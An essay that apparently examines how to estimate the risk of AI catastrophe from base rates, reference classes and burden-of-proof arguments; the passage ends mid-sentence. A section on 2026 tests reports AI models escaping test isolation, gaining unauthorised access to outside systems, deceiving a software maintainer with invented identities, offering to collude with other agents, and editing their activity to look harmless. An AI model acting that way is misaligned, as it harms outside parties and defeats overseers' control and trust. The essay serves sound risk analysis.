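A hundred harmless inventions don't rule out a low but nonzero extinction rate, though Scott Alexander's imagined optimist took them to mean a rate of about 0%. If each invention had a 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity would still survive a hundred of them about 37% of the time.

Doctors face the same problem when a new treatment has harmed none of the patients who tried it. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the warning against reading too much into such a record. Statisticians have since worked out what conclusions it can support.

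### An upper bound and two estimates

Suppose each invention independently has the same chance θ of causing a catastrophe. The chance that n inventions in a row cause none is (1 − θ)ⁿ, which shrinks as θ grows. By convention, statisticians reject any rate that would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives this test satisfies (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so

θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

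*Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) explains why this is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. When θ is small, the logarithm of 1 − θ is about −θ, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

The result is an upper limit, not a best guess, and it depends on the cut-off used. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends a formula that lets researchers choose a different cut-off. With a cut-off of 1%, a record of a hundred harmless inventions rules out only rates above 4.5%, compared with 3% under the usual rule.

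To get a best guess, we need a prior. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession assumes that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After n inventions without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is then 1/(n + 2). Harold Jeffreys recommended a prior that puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, which makes the chance 0.5/(n + 1).

| n | What it might stand for | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys |
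|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A short list of the most powerful inventions | 26% | 8.3% | 4.5% |
| 24 | A list of general-purpose technologies, such as writing, steam power and electricity | 12% | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 100 | Alexander's major inventions since agriculture | 3% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

The Jeffreys estimates are about half of Laplace's. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) examines why two priors meant to express ignorance give different answers from the same data. Neither prior describes people's beliefs about inventions well. Before the first invention, when n is 0, both formulas give a 50% chance of catastrophe, but nobody thinks the first stone tool was that likely to end humanity.

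The biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a rule that is more favorable to optimists. As *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (2023) explains, it assigns a separate probability to the hypothesis that there are no exceptions, which here means that no invention can cause a catastrophe. If that hypothesis starts at 50% and Laplace's prior covers the rest, then after n inventions without a catastrophe, the chance that the next one causes a catastrophe is 1/(n + 2)². After a hundred inventions, that is about 0.01%, a hundredth of Laplace's figure. If the hypothesis starts at only 10%, the chance is about 0.08%.

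A single convincing possibility proof can sharply raise the risk estimate of an optimist who applies Haldane's rule to the record. With even starting odds, a hundred harmless inventions leave only a 1 in 102 chance that some inventions can cause a catastrophe. If the optimist then accepts that the hominids prove AI could displace people, the hypothesis that no invention can cause a catastrophe is false, and the estimated chance that the next one will goes back up to Laplace's 1%.

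### Bostrom's urn

All these formulas treat inventions as interchangeable. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) gives the standard picture, in which inventing something means drawing a ball from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom writes that nobody has drawn one so far because "we have just been lucky", not because policy has been careful.

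Bostrom's main example is the atomic bomb. Making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. He imagines a world in which a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass were enough. Governments could not have confiscated all the glass or kept the method secret for long, and somebody would have used it.

The story describes a world with different physics, so it isn't a possibility proof. It shows that people can make a discovery without knowing beforehand how dangerous it will be, but not that the real urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves that question open, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that there isn't one. By his definition, a technology can count as a black ball without causing extinction, if it leads to the death of 15% of the world's people or to something about as bad, such as a drop of more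 than half in world output that lasts over a decade.

The order in which technologies are invented also matters, because early ones are poor evidence about later ones if the most powerful ones come last. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that answers people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", uses the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy's comparison of technologies by their "blast radius". Swords do more damage than clubs, an accident at an explosives plant can flatten the streets around it, and nuclear weapons can wipe out whole cities. *Extinction of the human species* likewise predicts that further breakthroughs will make even more devastating weapons possible.

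Suppose only two of the hundred inventions, say nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, were powerful enough to kill everyone. Then n is 2, so the upper bound rises to 78% and Laplace's estimate to 25%. Even those two trials are unfinished, because both technologies still exist.

Optimists can fairly reply that the other 98 show how rarely an invention is that dangerous. If we knew nothing else about a new invention, its chance of causing a catastrophe would be roughly 2% × 25%, or 0.5%. But we know a lot about AI, and whether it belongs with the two or the 98 depends on what it can do.

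People may have avoided catastrophe through precautions as well as the luck Bostrom describes. In a contribution to *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo argues that scientists' warnings about the ozone layer and nuclear war described real threats, and that cooperation averted them. If caution explains the record, the formulas estimate the risk from inventions that people handle with similar caution, so optimists can't cite the result as a reason to be less careful with AI.

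The zero also depends on counting only inventions that destroyed all of humanity. Bostrom notes that the inventions that let Europeans cross oceans could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Tasmania, and that superior technology probably helped *Homo sapiens* replace the Neanderthals.

### Whether survivors can trust their own record

A more radical objection is that a clean record is worthless as evidence, because nobody would be alive to observe the record if a catastrophe had happened. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) developed this idea for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes.

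Their simplest model works like a set of 1,000 planets like the Earth. Each planet has a 50% chance of a huge eruption during some period, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of them. People also live on the 500 planets that had none. So only 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9%, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption, 50%, is 5.5 times as high.

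In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q the chance of surviving it, the share of inhabited planets with one in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

When Q is zero, the share is zero no matter how large P is. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in probability estimates based on history when the event would certainly kill everyone. By the same reasoning, a hundred harmless inventions would be no evidence about the risk of extinction from the next one.

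Probably the best reply is Teruji Thomas's *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas accepts that survivors should expect to find fewer disasters in their past than the true rate would suggest. But long survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he argues that the two effects cancel out. The figure of 5.5 describes what survivors should expect to find in their past if they already know the true chance, not what chance they should infer from the past they find.

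Suppose each invention carries either a 5% or a 0.01% chance of causing extinction, and we start with no idea which. Humanity would survive a hundred inventions only 0.6% of the time at the higher rate, compared with 99% at the lower. Although survivors would find a clean record in either case, the fact that we survived favours the lower rate by about 167 to 1.

A defender of the shadow argument would say our survival isn't evidence of low risk, because we could not have observed anything else. Thomas answers by imagining a Martian who watches the Earth and would have been alive whatever happened here. The Martian can treat the Earth's survival as evidence of low risk. An Earthling can know all the same facts about the Earth's history, and it's hard to see why knowing "I am the Earthling" should change the estimate. Thomas admits that his analysis depends on disputed choices about when our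 beliefs should match known chances. *Against Anthropic Shadow* concludes that simply counting past catastrophes is probably fine, but acknowledges that many smart people disagree.

Another reply is to test how large the bias could be. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) inferred from the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years that the chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and probably below 1 in 87,000. This is the same zero-event calculation, applied to years instead of inventions and with different cut-offs. The rule of three would give about 1 in 67,000.

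Snyder-Beattie and colleagues then supposed that humans needed time to become capable of studying their own past. In their simplest model, this less than doubled the bounds, however slowly that ability developed. If extinction were very likely each year, the few species that survived to do science would have developed it early, and would look back on a short history. The bias becomes severe only if the ability always takes about the same long time to develop, which they consider implausible.

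So survivors can learn from their record, and this objection does not defeat the optimists' use of it. However, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say they can offer no similar guarantee for risks our ancestors did not face, such as nuclear or biological warfare. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, finds flaws in the argument from deep history even for natural hazards. If the shadow argument were right, it would only remove the optimists' evidence, not show that the risk is high.

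### What smaller disasters add

Survivorship bias matters little when counting disasters that most people live through. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Jacob Steinhardt collected major wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and episodes of forced labour from Wikipedia's lists. He found 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people in less than a decade. Such events occurred at a rate of about 2% a year.

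A disaster that kills ten times as large a share of the population is about a tenth as frequent. This pattern implies about a 0.2% chance per year of a disaster that kills 10% of the population, or 5% over the next 25 years. The data have problems, since people recorded recent disasters better than older ones, and the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm.

Extending the pattern to the death of everyone would give 0.02% a year, or 2% a century. But that can't have been the rate for most of human history, because it implies about 40 extinctions in 200,000 years. Either the pattern breaks down before extinction or the danger is recent. The pattern plausibly breaks down for epidemics because, as Steinhardt notes, a pathogen that kills too many of its hosts runs out of ways to spread. *Extinction of the human species* adds that, to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill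 nearly everyone across the wide range of environments people live in.

No technology directly caused any of these events, which helps the optimists because it means their record contains no disasters even at a threshold far below extinction. Suppose disasters from technology follow the same pattern, with those that kill everyone a hundred times rarer than those that kill at least 1% of people. Laplace's rule gives the hundred-and-first invention a 1% chance of killing at least 1% of people, so its chance of killing everyone would be about 0.01%.

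The word "directly" matters because a war fought with bombers counts as a war. A bigger difficulty is that AI takeovers may not come in a range of sizes. If an AI that wanted control behaved well until it could win, as many pessimists fear, there would be no smaller takeovers to count. People could also lose control permanently without many deaths, which a scale based on deaths would miss.

Steinhardt uses the record to lower his prior for AI, then raises the estimate for other reasons. He notes that the deadliest disasters have come from self-replicating organisms, coordinated groups of people and very large natural events. AI systems can copy themselves and could learn to coordinate, which few earlier technologies could do. His count gives a 5% chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years, and he adds 10 percentage points for AI based on his own judgement.

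### One invention and a century of them

A small risk from each invention can add up to a large one. Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m inventions, after n without any, is

m / (n + m + 1)

The table applies each method to a record of a hundred harmless inventions.

| Further inventions | 95% upper bound | Laplace | Jeffreys | Haldane, with even starting odds |
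|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 26% | 9% | 5% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 95% | 50% | 29% | 0.5% |

The last row shows how little a clean record limits the risk over an equally long future. A rate that gave humanity only a 5% chance of surviving the first hundred inventions would give it the same 5% chance of surviving the next hundred.

How many inventions a century will bring depends on how we count them. RobertHarling (2020), in *A toy model for technological existential risk*, applied Laplace's rule to Bostrom's urn in several ways. Counting one draw a year over the 10,000 years since agriculture began gives a 1% chance of extinction in the next century. Starting the count 250 years ago raises it to 28%. Counting one draw per person-year gives 62%, and one per billion dollars of world output gives 90%.

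RobertHarling noticed that the size of a draw hardly affects the result. This is because, when n and m are large, the result is the share of all draws, past and future, that are still to come. Someone who expects the next century to produce most of history's economic output will therefore get a high result whatever the urn contains.

Steinhardt offers weak evidence against using output as the clock. He calculates that world output has doubled as many times since 1900 as it did between the year 0 and 1900, yet he sees no matching rise in catastrophes. The evidence is weak because the catastrophes he counts aren't mainly technological. Nuño Sempere, commenting on RobertHarling's post, makes a more basic criticism. In his experience Laplace's rule gives probabilities that are too high, and he would allow some chance that the urn has no black balls. That is Haldane's assumption, and it accounts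 for the difference between 50% and 0.5% in the table.

For a single invention about which we know nothing special, the record supports putting the chance of catastrophe at 1% or less and makes anything much above 3% hard to believe. For a century of inventions, it supports almost any figure from under 1% to about 50%. The figure depends mostly on how likely we thought it was, before looking at the record, that no invention could cause a catastrophe.

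## Which past events advanced AI should be counted with

A hundred harmless inventions suggest a low risk from AI only if AI belongs in the same category as ploughs and telephones. Someone who groups AI with new species will get a very different estimate of the risk, and counting past cases more carefully won't show which category is right.

### The reference class problem

The probability we give an event can depend on how we classify it. Suppose 5% of 50-year-old men die within ten years, compared with 12% of those who smoke and 2% of those who run marathons. A 50-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons belongs to all three groups. Looking only at smokers who run marathons would help if there were enough of them, but each detail we add shrinks the group, until he is its only member.

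Philosophers usually regard the reference class problem as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability by how often something happens in a class of events. Alan Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), argues that other accounts of probability face versions of it, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. If he is right, neither side in the AI debate can escape the problem by calling its figure a personal judgement.

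*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. An insurer can do well across thousands of customers without settling which class is right for any one of them. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe are predicting a single case, so these methods offer them only limited help.

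Scott Alexander's two base rates are an extreme example of how much the choice of past events matters. The economist Tyler Cowen had argued that nobody can foresee the long-term effects of a radical technology, and that extinction from AI is a distant possibility like every other future. Replying on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wondered whether Cowen was relying on a low base rate for things that kill everyone. Counting AI with the hundred harmless inventions would give such a rate. But AI may also be a more intelligent successor to its makers, and in Alexander's telling each of about a dozen such successors, starting with *Homo habilis*, wiped out its predecessor.

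Writers on LessWrong call this kind of exchange reference class tennis. Each side answers the other's class with one of its own, and neither argues for its choice. Alexander repeats their advice that the only way to win is not to play. He thinks that choosing a base rate for AI takes an argument, which makes it as hard as any other way of approaching the question. He also imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody has a base rate for that, but this shouldn't reassure anybody.

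### Freitas-Groff's six classes

Zach Freitas-Groff, who found one likely displacement among about eighteen hominids, compared a much wider range of reference classes in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023). He knew of no earlier attempt to do this for superhuman AI. He separately estimated the chance that such an AI causes human extinction and the share of the resources now available to humans that it would come to control.

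Five of his six classes give a figure for extinction within fifty years.

| Class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| New species much more capable than existing ones | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
| Past inventions that might have looked threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products with serious defects | Almost 0 | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |
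| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |

The sixth class, governments and companies, contributes only to his estimates of control.

Freitas-Groff first weighted estimates equally, then reduced the weight of those that overlapped. Among the classes, he gave new species the most weight, known threats the next most, and all others far less. New species also have the highest average estimate, so they account for most of his overall average of 3.75%.

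That is an ordinary weighted average. He also calculated a geometric mean, which very small numbers pull down much further, and got 0.03%. The choice of average changes the answer more than a hundredfold, even if everyone agrees on the classes. The ordinary average is the right one for somebody who doesn't know which class AI belongs to. If the true rate is equally likely to be 10% or 0.001%, the overall risk is about 5%. The geometric mean of those two rates is 0.1%, which is far too low when there is a 50% chance that the rate is 10%.

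Freitas-Groff got a probability of extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted the reference classes. For AI control of humanity's current resources, he got between 5% and 60%.

**New species.** About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans reached them. The rate is therefore 50% if humans are the only relevant newcomers. But Freitas-Groff knew of no other great ape that had driven a species to extinction. Dividing the 50% by the eight living species of great ape gives about 6%, and dividing it by roughly 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. All three figures use the same extinctions, so someone who has chosen new species as the reference class must still decide which species to count as newcomers.

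I expect few pessimists would accept the division by 450, because it treats AI as no more likely to resemble a human than to resemble a lemur. They worry about an AI more capable than humans, and Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the most intelligent species also caused the most extinctions. But people can inspect and retrain AI systems, and mammoths had no such control over the humans who hunted them.

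He also had to decide how quickly AI would act, since the megafauna took thousands of years to disappear. He gave half the weight to AI acting at the speed of a biological species, which would mean almost no extinctions in fifty years. He gave the other half to AI acting in proportion to the computing done, which would fit the whole effect into fifty years.

People reached the Americas and Australia suddenly and apparently killed off 62–80% of the megafauna there, compared with only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees this difference as an analogy for the worry that AI will improve too fast for people to adapt.

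**Past inventions.** Freitas-Groff went through a timeline of inventions and picked those for which he could tell a story ending in something close to extinction. None had caused it, so he used the Jeffreys prior, which gives 0.5/(n + 1) after n harmless cases. His lowest figure, 0.61%, reveals how many inventions he counted:

n = 0.5/0.0061 − 1 ≈ 81

A second figure confirms it. He calculated that such a clean record would have only a 1% chance of occurring if the rate were 5.53%, which is 1 − 0.01^(1/81).

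Grouping similar inventions into categories left him with only nine cases and raised the estimate to 5%. A third way of counting left about seven, which raised it to 6.3%. The estimate thus rises tenfold only because the cases are counted differently. He suspects that all these figures are too high, because the Jeffreys prior starts at 50% and leaves out everything else we know about human survival.

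One of Freitas-Groff's comparisons counts AI with known threats, those for which researchers have some data or physical theory. His highest estimate extrapolates from past bioterrorist attacks to one that kills eight billion people, which gives a chance of about 1 in 90,000 a year, or 0.056% over fifty years. He thinks such figures are probably too low for AI, because killing everyone by accident is hard and an AI could pursue a goal. But bioterrorists pursue goals too, so this argument applies less to the bioterrorism estimate than to one based on asteroids. A better reason to think the bioterrorism estimate is too low is that an AI could be much more capable than a bioterrorist.

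The estimates for control of resources are based on the share of land that humans use, the share of work that AI might do, the chance that a major invention transforms society, and the power of governments and companies. Their overall average is 16% or 26%, depending on the type of average.

These figures don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, because an AI could run much of the economy on people's instructions, which Freitas-Groff notes might even increase human potential. He suggests that the risk of catastrophe, including permanent loss of control, lies between his estimates for extinction and those for control by AI. That seems reasonable, but none of his classes separates an AI that manages resources for people from one that takes resources from them.

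He concludes that "the playing field for reference class tennis is large". He still thinks the exercise is a worthwhile start to a conversation, because it shows which comparison somebody must rely on to reach a given number. The only class he found that puts the risk of extinction well above 50% is the megafauna that humans wiped out, but many of his classes give more than a negligible risk.

### How much weight a class needs

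Someone who is unsure where AI belongs can average the rates, weighting each by the chance that it is the right one:

P(catastrophe) = w × s + (1 − w) × i

Here s is the rate for successor species, i is the rate for inventions, and w is the probability that AI belongs with successor species. Laplace's rule gives an i of about 1% after a hundred harmless inventions. The table shows how large w must be for the combined rate to be 10%, given different counts of hominids. The counts differ because people define displacement differently and include different species.

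| Displacements counted | Rate by Laplace's rule | Weight needed for a total of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 93% | 10% |
| 1 of 3 | 40% | 23% |
| 1 of 7 | 22% | 42% |
| 1 of 18 | 10% | 100% |

With Alexander's dozen, a person can be 90% sure that AI is just another invention and still reach a 10% risk. With Freitas-Groff's count, they would have to be certain that AI belongs with successor species to reach the same risk. Much of the disagreement between two people who both cite the hominids could therefore come from s, the risk if AI belongs with successor species, and the rest from w, the probability that it does. Fossils provide some evidence about s but almost none about w.

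The formula also shows how confident people must be to hold an extreme view. An optimist who accepts the 93% rate and wants a total below 2% must be about 99% sure that AI belongs with inventions. A pessimist who wants a total of 90% must be about 97% sure that it doesn't. It is easier for the optimist to dispute the 93% rate, since every species in the human line except ours has died out, whatever the cause. If the rate were 10%, the optimist would need to be only 89% sure that AI belongs with inventions to get a total below 2%.

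This calculation assumes that one of the two rates is right for AI. But AI might be partly like an invention and partly like a species, with a rate that can't be found in either record. The weight is also a judgement about which features of AI matter, not a frequency, and people can give reasons for it.

### Tools and agents

Companies design and sell AI as they do other inventions, and they withdraw versions that customers dislike, so they have a strong incentive to make systems that do what people want. Freitas-Groff thinks past technologies are perhaps the most obvious class to put superhuman AI in.

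Unlike a plough, the agents that AI companies now sell choose their own steps toward a goal, and this is the main reason to compare AI with a species. Freitas-Groff gives that comparison the most weight partly because most arguments for AI risk are about intelligence in general. One of them is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will all tend to preserve themselves and gather resources.

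If that is true of intelligent agents in general, it should be true of clever animals, so their history partly tests the theory. Other great apes have not taken over their surroundings or driven out other species, which counts against the broadest version of the theory. A pessimist can reply that gorillas may want more resources but can't plan well enough to get them. The theory then depends on ability as well as goals, and humans are the animals that fit it best.

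Governments and companies don't fit neatly into either category. People create them for a purpose, like tools, but they also pursue goals over many years and can do things that no individual could. They now control a large part of the world's resources and have not caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff finds this class less informative than new species, mainly because organisations consist of people, so their resources are hard to separate from those of individuals. He adds that his figures for this class might be too high, since people may yield resources to an organisation more willingly than to an AI.

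The class includes the East India Company, which was founded to trade but acquired power over a great many people. It shows that an organisation may not stay within its assigned purpose, although the shareholders and officials behind this one had ambitions of their own.

### What models did during tests in 2026

Evidence about existing systems can help decide between these comparisons. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described three cases in which its Claude models reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment.

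Soon afterwards, *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also counted 10 test runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious, an agent invented identities to deceive the maintainer of a software project, without being told to deceive anyone. But the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, and it had not specifically forbidden such behaviour.

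Anthropic first described its own three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the test setup had mistakenly left internet access open and the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. After studying the incidents further and finding a fourth, Anthropic (2026) concluded that the models were misaligned because they had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly kept trying to finish the task. But Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the assigned task, had coordinated or had tried to evade oversight.

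The British case was worse in some respects. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with others, and when somebody publicly challenged an agent's contribution, that agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Even so, AISI concluded that the agents did all this to complete the task it had set them. In a statement to Axios for *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic called for a broader conversation about how to evaluate increasingly capable agents safely.

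So the models acted like agents in choosing methods that nobody had authorised, but their final goals still came from people. This makes AI harder to class with tools such as ploughs, but it also differs from *Homo sapiens*, whose goals Neanderthals did not assign. A closer comparison might be a contractor who breaks the law to finish a job. Such a contractor can do great harm without wanting to rule anybody, and a powerful one might seize control if the job seemed to require it.

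The evidence on whether developers can correct a model's misalignment is also mixed. In a simulated repeat of one test, Anthropic found that the model behind its most worrying incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Developers can apparently make a successor less reckless, which no earlier hominid could do. But 30% is still high, Anthropic could not identify a single root cause, and its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It also warned that models may behave differently outside a simulation.

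None of this provides a base rate for ordinary use. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but those runs combined a hard task with open internet access and missing safeguards. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe as its four, but in many of those transcripts the model presumably had no opportunity to do anything similar. AISI wrote that it couldn't yet say how likely the behaviour was elsewhere, only that it was "possible, sustained, and new". That finding is a possibility proof for unsanctioned action by an AI, and it doesn't depend on an analogy with hominids.

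### Whether "AI is different" can be refuted

Pessimists often respond to reassuring precedents by saying that AI is different. *But AI is Different*, a 2026 guest essay in the newsletter AI Policy Takes, argues that this response lets them dismiss any evidence against their view. When someone notes that people have controlled coerced populations for millennia, pessimists reply that a superintelligence would be more capable and more alien. When someone points to shortages of computing power that slow AI down, they reply that a more capable system would find a way around them.

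The essay identifies three ways people can avoid refutation: placing superintelligence outside every reference class, assuming that enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle, or inventing whatever difference their argument needs. The essay says that because evidence from present systems can't refute claims about a future one, well-informed people can share the same facts and still disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

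This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats intelligence as a solution to every problem. It is also a fair criticism of any pessimist who counts bad behaviour by today's models as a warning and good behaviour as a sign that they are hiding something, because an observation can't support a theory unless its absence would count against it.

But a pessimist can meet that standard by committing to a prediction. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone starts with a 10% chance that AI belongs with successor species, and thinks incidents like those of 2026 would be 80% likely if it does and 40% likely if it doesn't. They must then raise their estimate if such incidents happen and lower it if they don't.

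| What testers find | Chance that AI belongs with successor species | Total risk, with rates of 93% and 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tests | 10% | 10% |
| Incidents | 18% | 18% |
| No incidents | 4% | 4% |

A critic can dispute the 80% and the 40%. In particular, hominids never had to disobey a maker to displace a rival, so the incidents may be weak evidence about whether AI resembles them. Further research could help settle this dispute, which is about a specific feature of AI.

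One commenter on the essay accepts that past technologies are a good guide to how fast AI will spread through the economy, but thinks they are a poor guide to whether AI will do all human intellectual work. Electricity and telephones had no obvious way to do all that work, whereas AI does. For questions such as how likely humans are to lose control, the commenter sees no good alternative to reasoning from concepts, and recommends humility about the results.

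That is the right answer to a demand for base rates where none exist. Alexander's starship would also be different, and it would be foolish to wait for more starships before thinking about it. But the lack of data doesn't make conceptual arguments reliable. *But AI is Different* points out that people still disagree about what ended slavery and how much the internet has added to GDP, despite extensive records, and argues that predictions about an unprecedented system should be even less reliable.

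Another commenter, which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent called Luci and acknowledged a stake in the matter, replied that if we understand too little to say that AI falls outside a reference class, we also understand too little to insist that it belongs in one. This point is sound but limited. A pessimist who says that AI is unlike anything before it can't then use the hominids to estimate a rate, and an optimist who calls it just another technology has to explain why its ability to act on its own makes no difference.

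Some claimed differences between AI and past cases are much easier to defend than others. Developers can copy an AI in moments, while ploughs, people and *Homo erectus* could not multiply that quickly. Anyone can check this difference, and it affects how fast AI could spread. The claim that a sufficiently intelligent AI would get around any safeguard can't be tested, because it doesn't specify the safeguard or the method.

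## How probable a catastrophe must be before it calls for action

Two people can agree on how likely a catastrophe is and still disagree about what to do. One might think AI companies should have to show that a system is safe before they build it, while the other thinks worried people should have to show that it is dangerous before governments restrict it. Perhaps pessimists and optimists talk past each other because they disagree about who has the burden of proof. If so, a pessimist might think a single precedent is enough to call for action, while an optimist dismisses it.

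Tyler Cowen puts the burden of proof on the pessimists, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do when they ask forecasters to convince a sceptic before governments limit people's freedom. Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, quotes a summary of his position, according to which people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to strengthen the state over a risk that is far from certain.

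### Cowen and the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

Cowen had given his reasons two months earlier in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023). When printing began, nobody foresaw that it would make the scientific revolution possible or spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. Nobody foresaw the long-term effects of fire or fossil fuels either. Yet Cowen thinks anyone replaying history would choose to have the printing press. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, in which every specific future, including extinction, is only a distant possibility. He supports alignment research and has funded some, but thinks people should "take the plunge".

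He also suggests why long arguments about AI tend to end in pessimism. Destroying things is easier than creating them, so it is easier to describe how everything ends than how a transformed society would hold together. This is a good reason to distrust a conviction that grows with every hour of argument, but it doesn't establish how large the risk is.

In his reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy, which is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Nobody would reason this way about the alien starship in Alexander's example. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders in search of uranium, or they might have died long ago. Someone could list a hundred possibilities, including extinction, treat them as equally likely, and conclude that the chance of extinction is 1%. But that figure depends on how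 the person divides up the possibilities. If they listed fifty kinds of scientist, the figure would fall even though they had learned nothing more about the aliens.

Alexander's rule for total ignorance has the same weakness. He says that someone who has no idea whether "bloxors are greeblic" should give it a 50% chance. But if greeblic is one of ten colours, giving each colour a 50% chance makes the probabilities add up to 500%. Ignorance alone justifies neither a 50% nor a 1% chance of extinction. Alexander's estimate of 33% doesn't depend on the rule, since he says he reached it by thinking about the question at length.

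He also rejects the idea that an unproven danger has no chance of happening. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, he recalls, doctors found no studies of whether the virus spread between people, and told the public there was no evidence that it did. He asks what probability Cowen means by a "distant possibility", and suspects the phrase lets Cowen avoid choosing one.

These replies refute the argument Alexander describes, but they don't address Cowen's best point. Cowen expects readers to ask whether they should board a plane if they have no idea whether it can land. He answers that staying on the ground isn't an option, because Americans have lived through an unusually safe period with little radical technological change, and that period is ending whatever they do about AI. He also argues that AI could bring immense benefits and help with other existential risks, and that if the United States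 waits, China may build it first. He sees no prospect of an international agreement.

This version compares two dangerous courses of action, so it doesn't assume that uncertainty is safe. The starship story doesn't answer it, because the people in that story don't have to choose between the ship and another danger.

But the comparison depends on forecasts that Cowen says nobody can make. If the medium-term effects of AI are unforeseeable, he can't know that it will reduce other existential risks or that its benefits will outweigh its harms. We know the printing press was worth having because we know how it turned out. If building AI quickly added ten percentage points to the risk of extinction and reduced the risk from other sources by only two, the end of a safe period would be no reason to hurry. So Alexander is right to ask for a number, and Cowen also needs one for the alternatives.

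### A threshold for action

A simple rule shows how the number matters. Suppose a policy costs a share c of everything at stake and removes a share r of the risk. If the probability of catastrophe without the policy is p, the policy saves p × r of what is at stake. It is worth its cost if p × r is greater than c, or

p > c/r

A policy that costs 1% and halves the risk is therefore worth adopting if the probability of catastrophe exceeds 2%. This calculation includes the full cost even if the catastrophe still happens. If only survivors bear the cost, the threshold falls slightly, to 1.98%.

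| Cost of the policy (c) | Share of the risk it removes (r) | Worth adopting if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 20% |

Someone who gives catastrophe a 33% chance should support all four policies, and someone who gives it a 0.01% chance should reject them all. They disagree about the risk, so moving the burden of proof from one to the other wouldn't settle their disagreement. The burden matters more for people with estimates of around 5%, who could reasonably support or reject a policy depending on what they expect it to cost and achieve.

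A possibility proof can't settle whether to act, because it shows only that the probability of catastrophe is above zero, and a policy with downsides is justified only if that probability exceeds some threshold that is also above zero. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* seems to disagree, since its author feels that a bare possibility "should be enough". That possibility would not justify banning AI, but the essay uses it to recommend peace, the rule of law, a deeper understanding of the technology and governments that can respond sanely to surprises. Most of these would be worth having even without AI, so their benefits roughly match or exceed their downsides.

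A low base rate doesn't rule out action either. After a hundred harmless inventions, Laplace's rule gives a 1% chance that the next one will be catastrophic. That is too low to justify a policy with a 2% threshold, but it is five times the threshold for the cheapest policy in the table. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* argues that because the base rate for human extinction is zero, estimates of the threat from technology "ought to start from zero". Taken literally, this would mean that no evidence could raise the estimate, because updating multiplies the starting probability and any multiple of zero is zero.

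Even a tiny estimate may hide a larger risk. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg explain in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), an expert who calculates the chance of a disaster is really giving the chance *if the calculation is sound*. Suppose an optimist uses Haldane's rule to reach 0.01%, but there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, in which case the risk is 5%. The overall risk is

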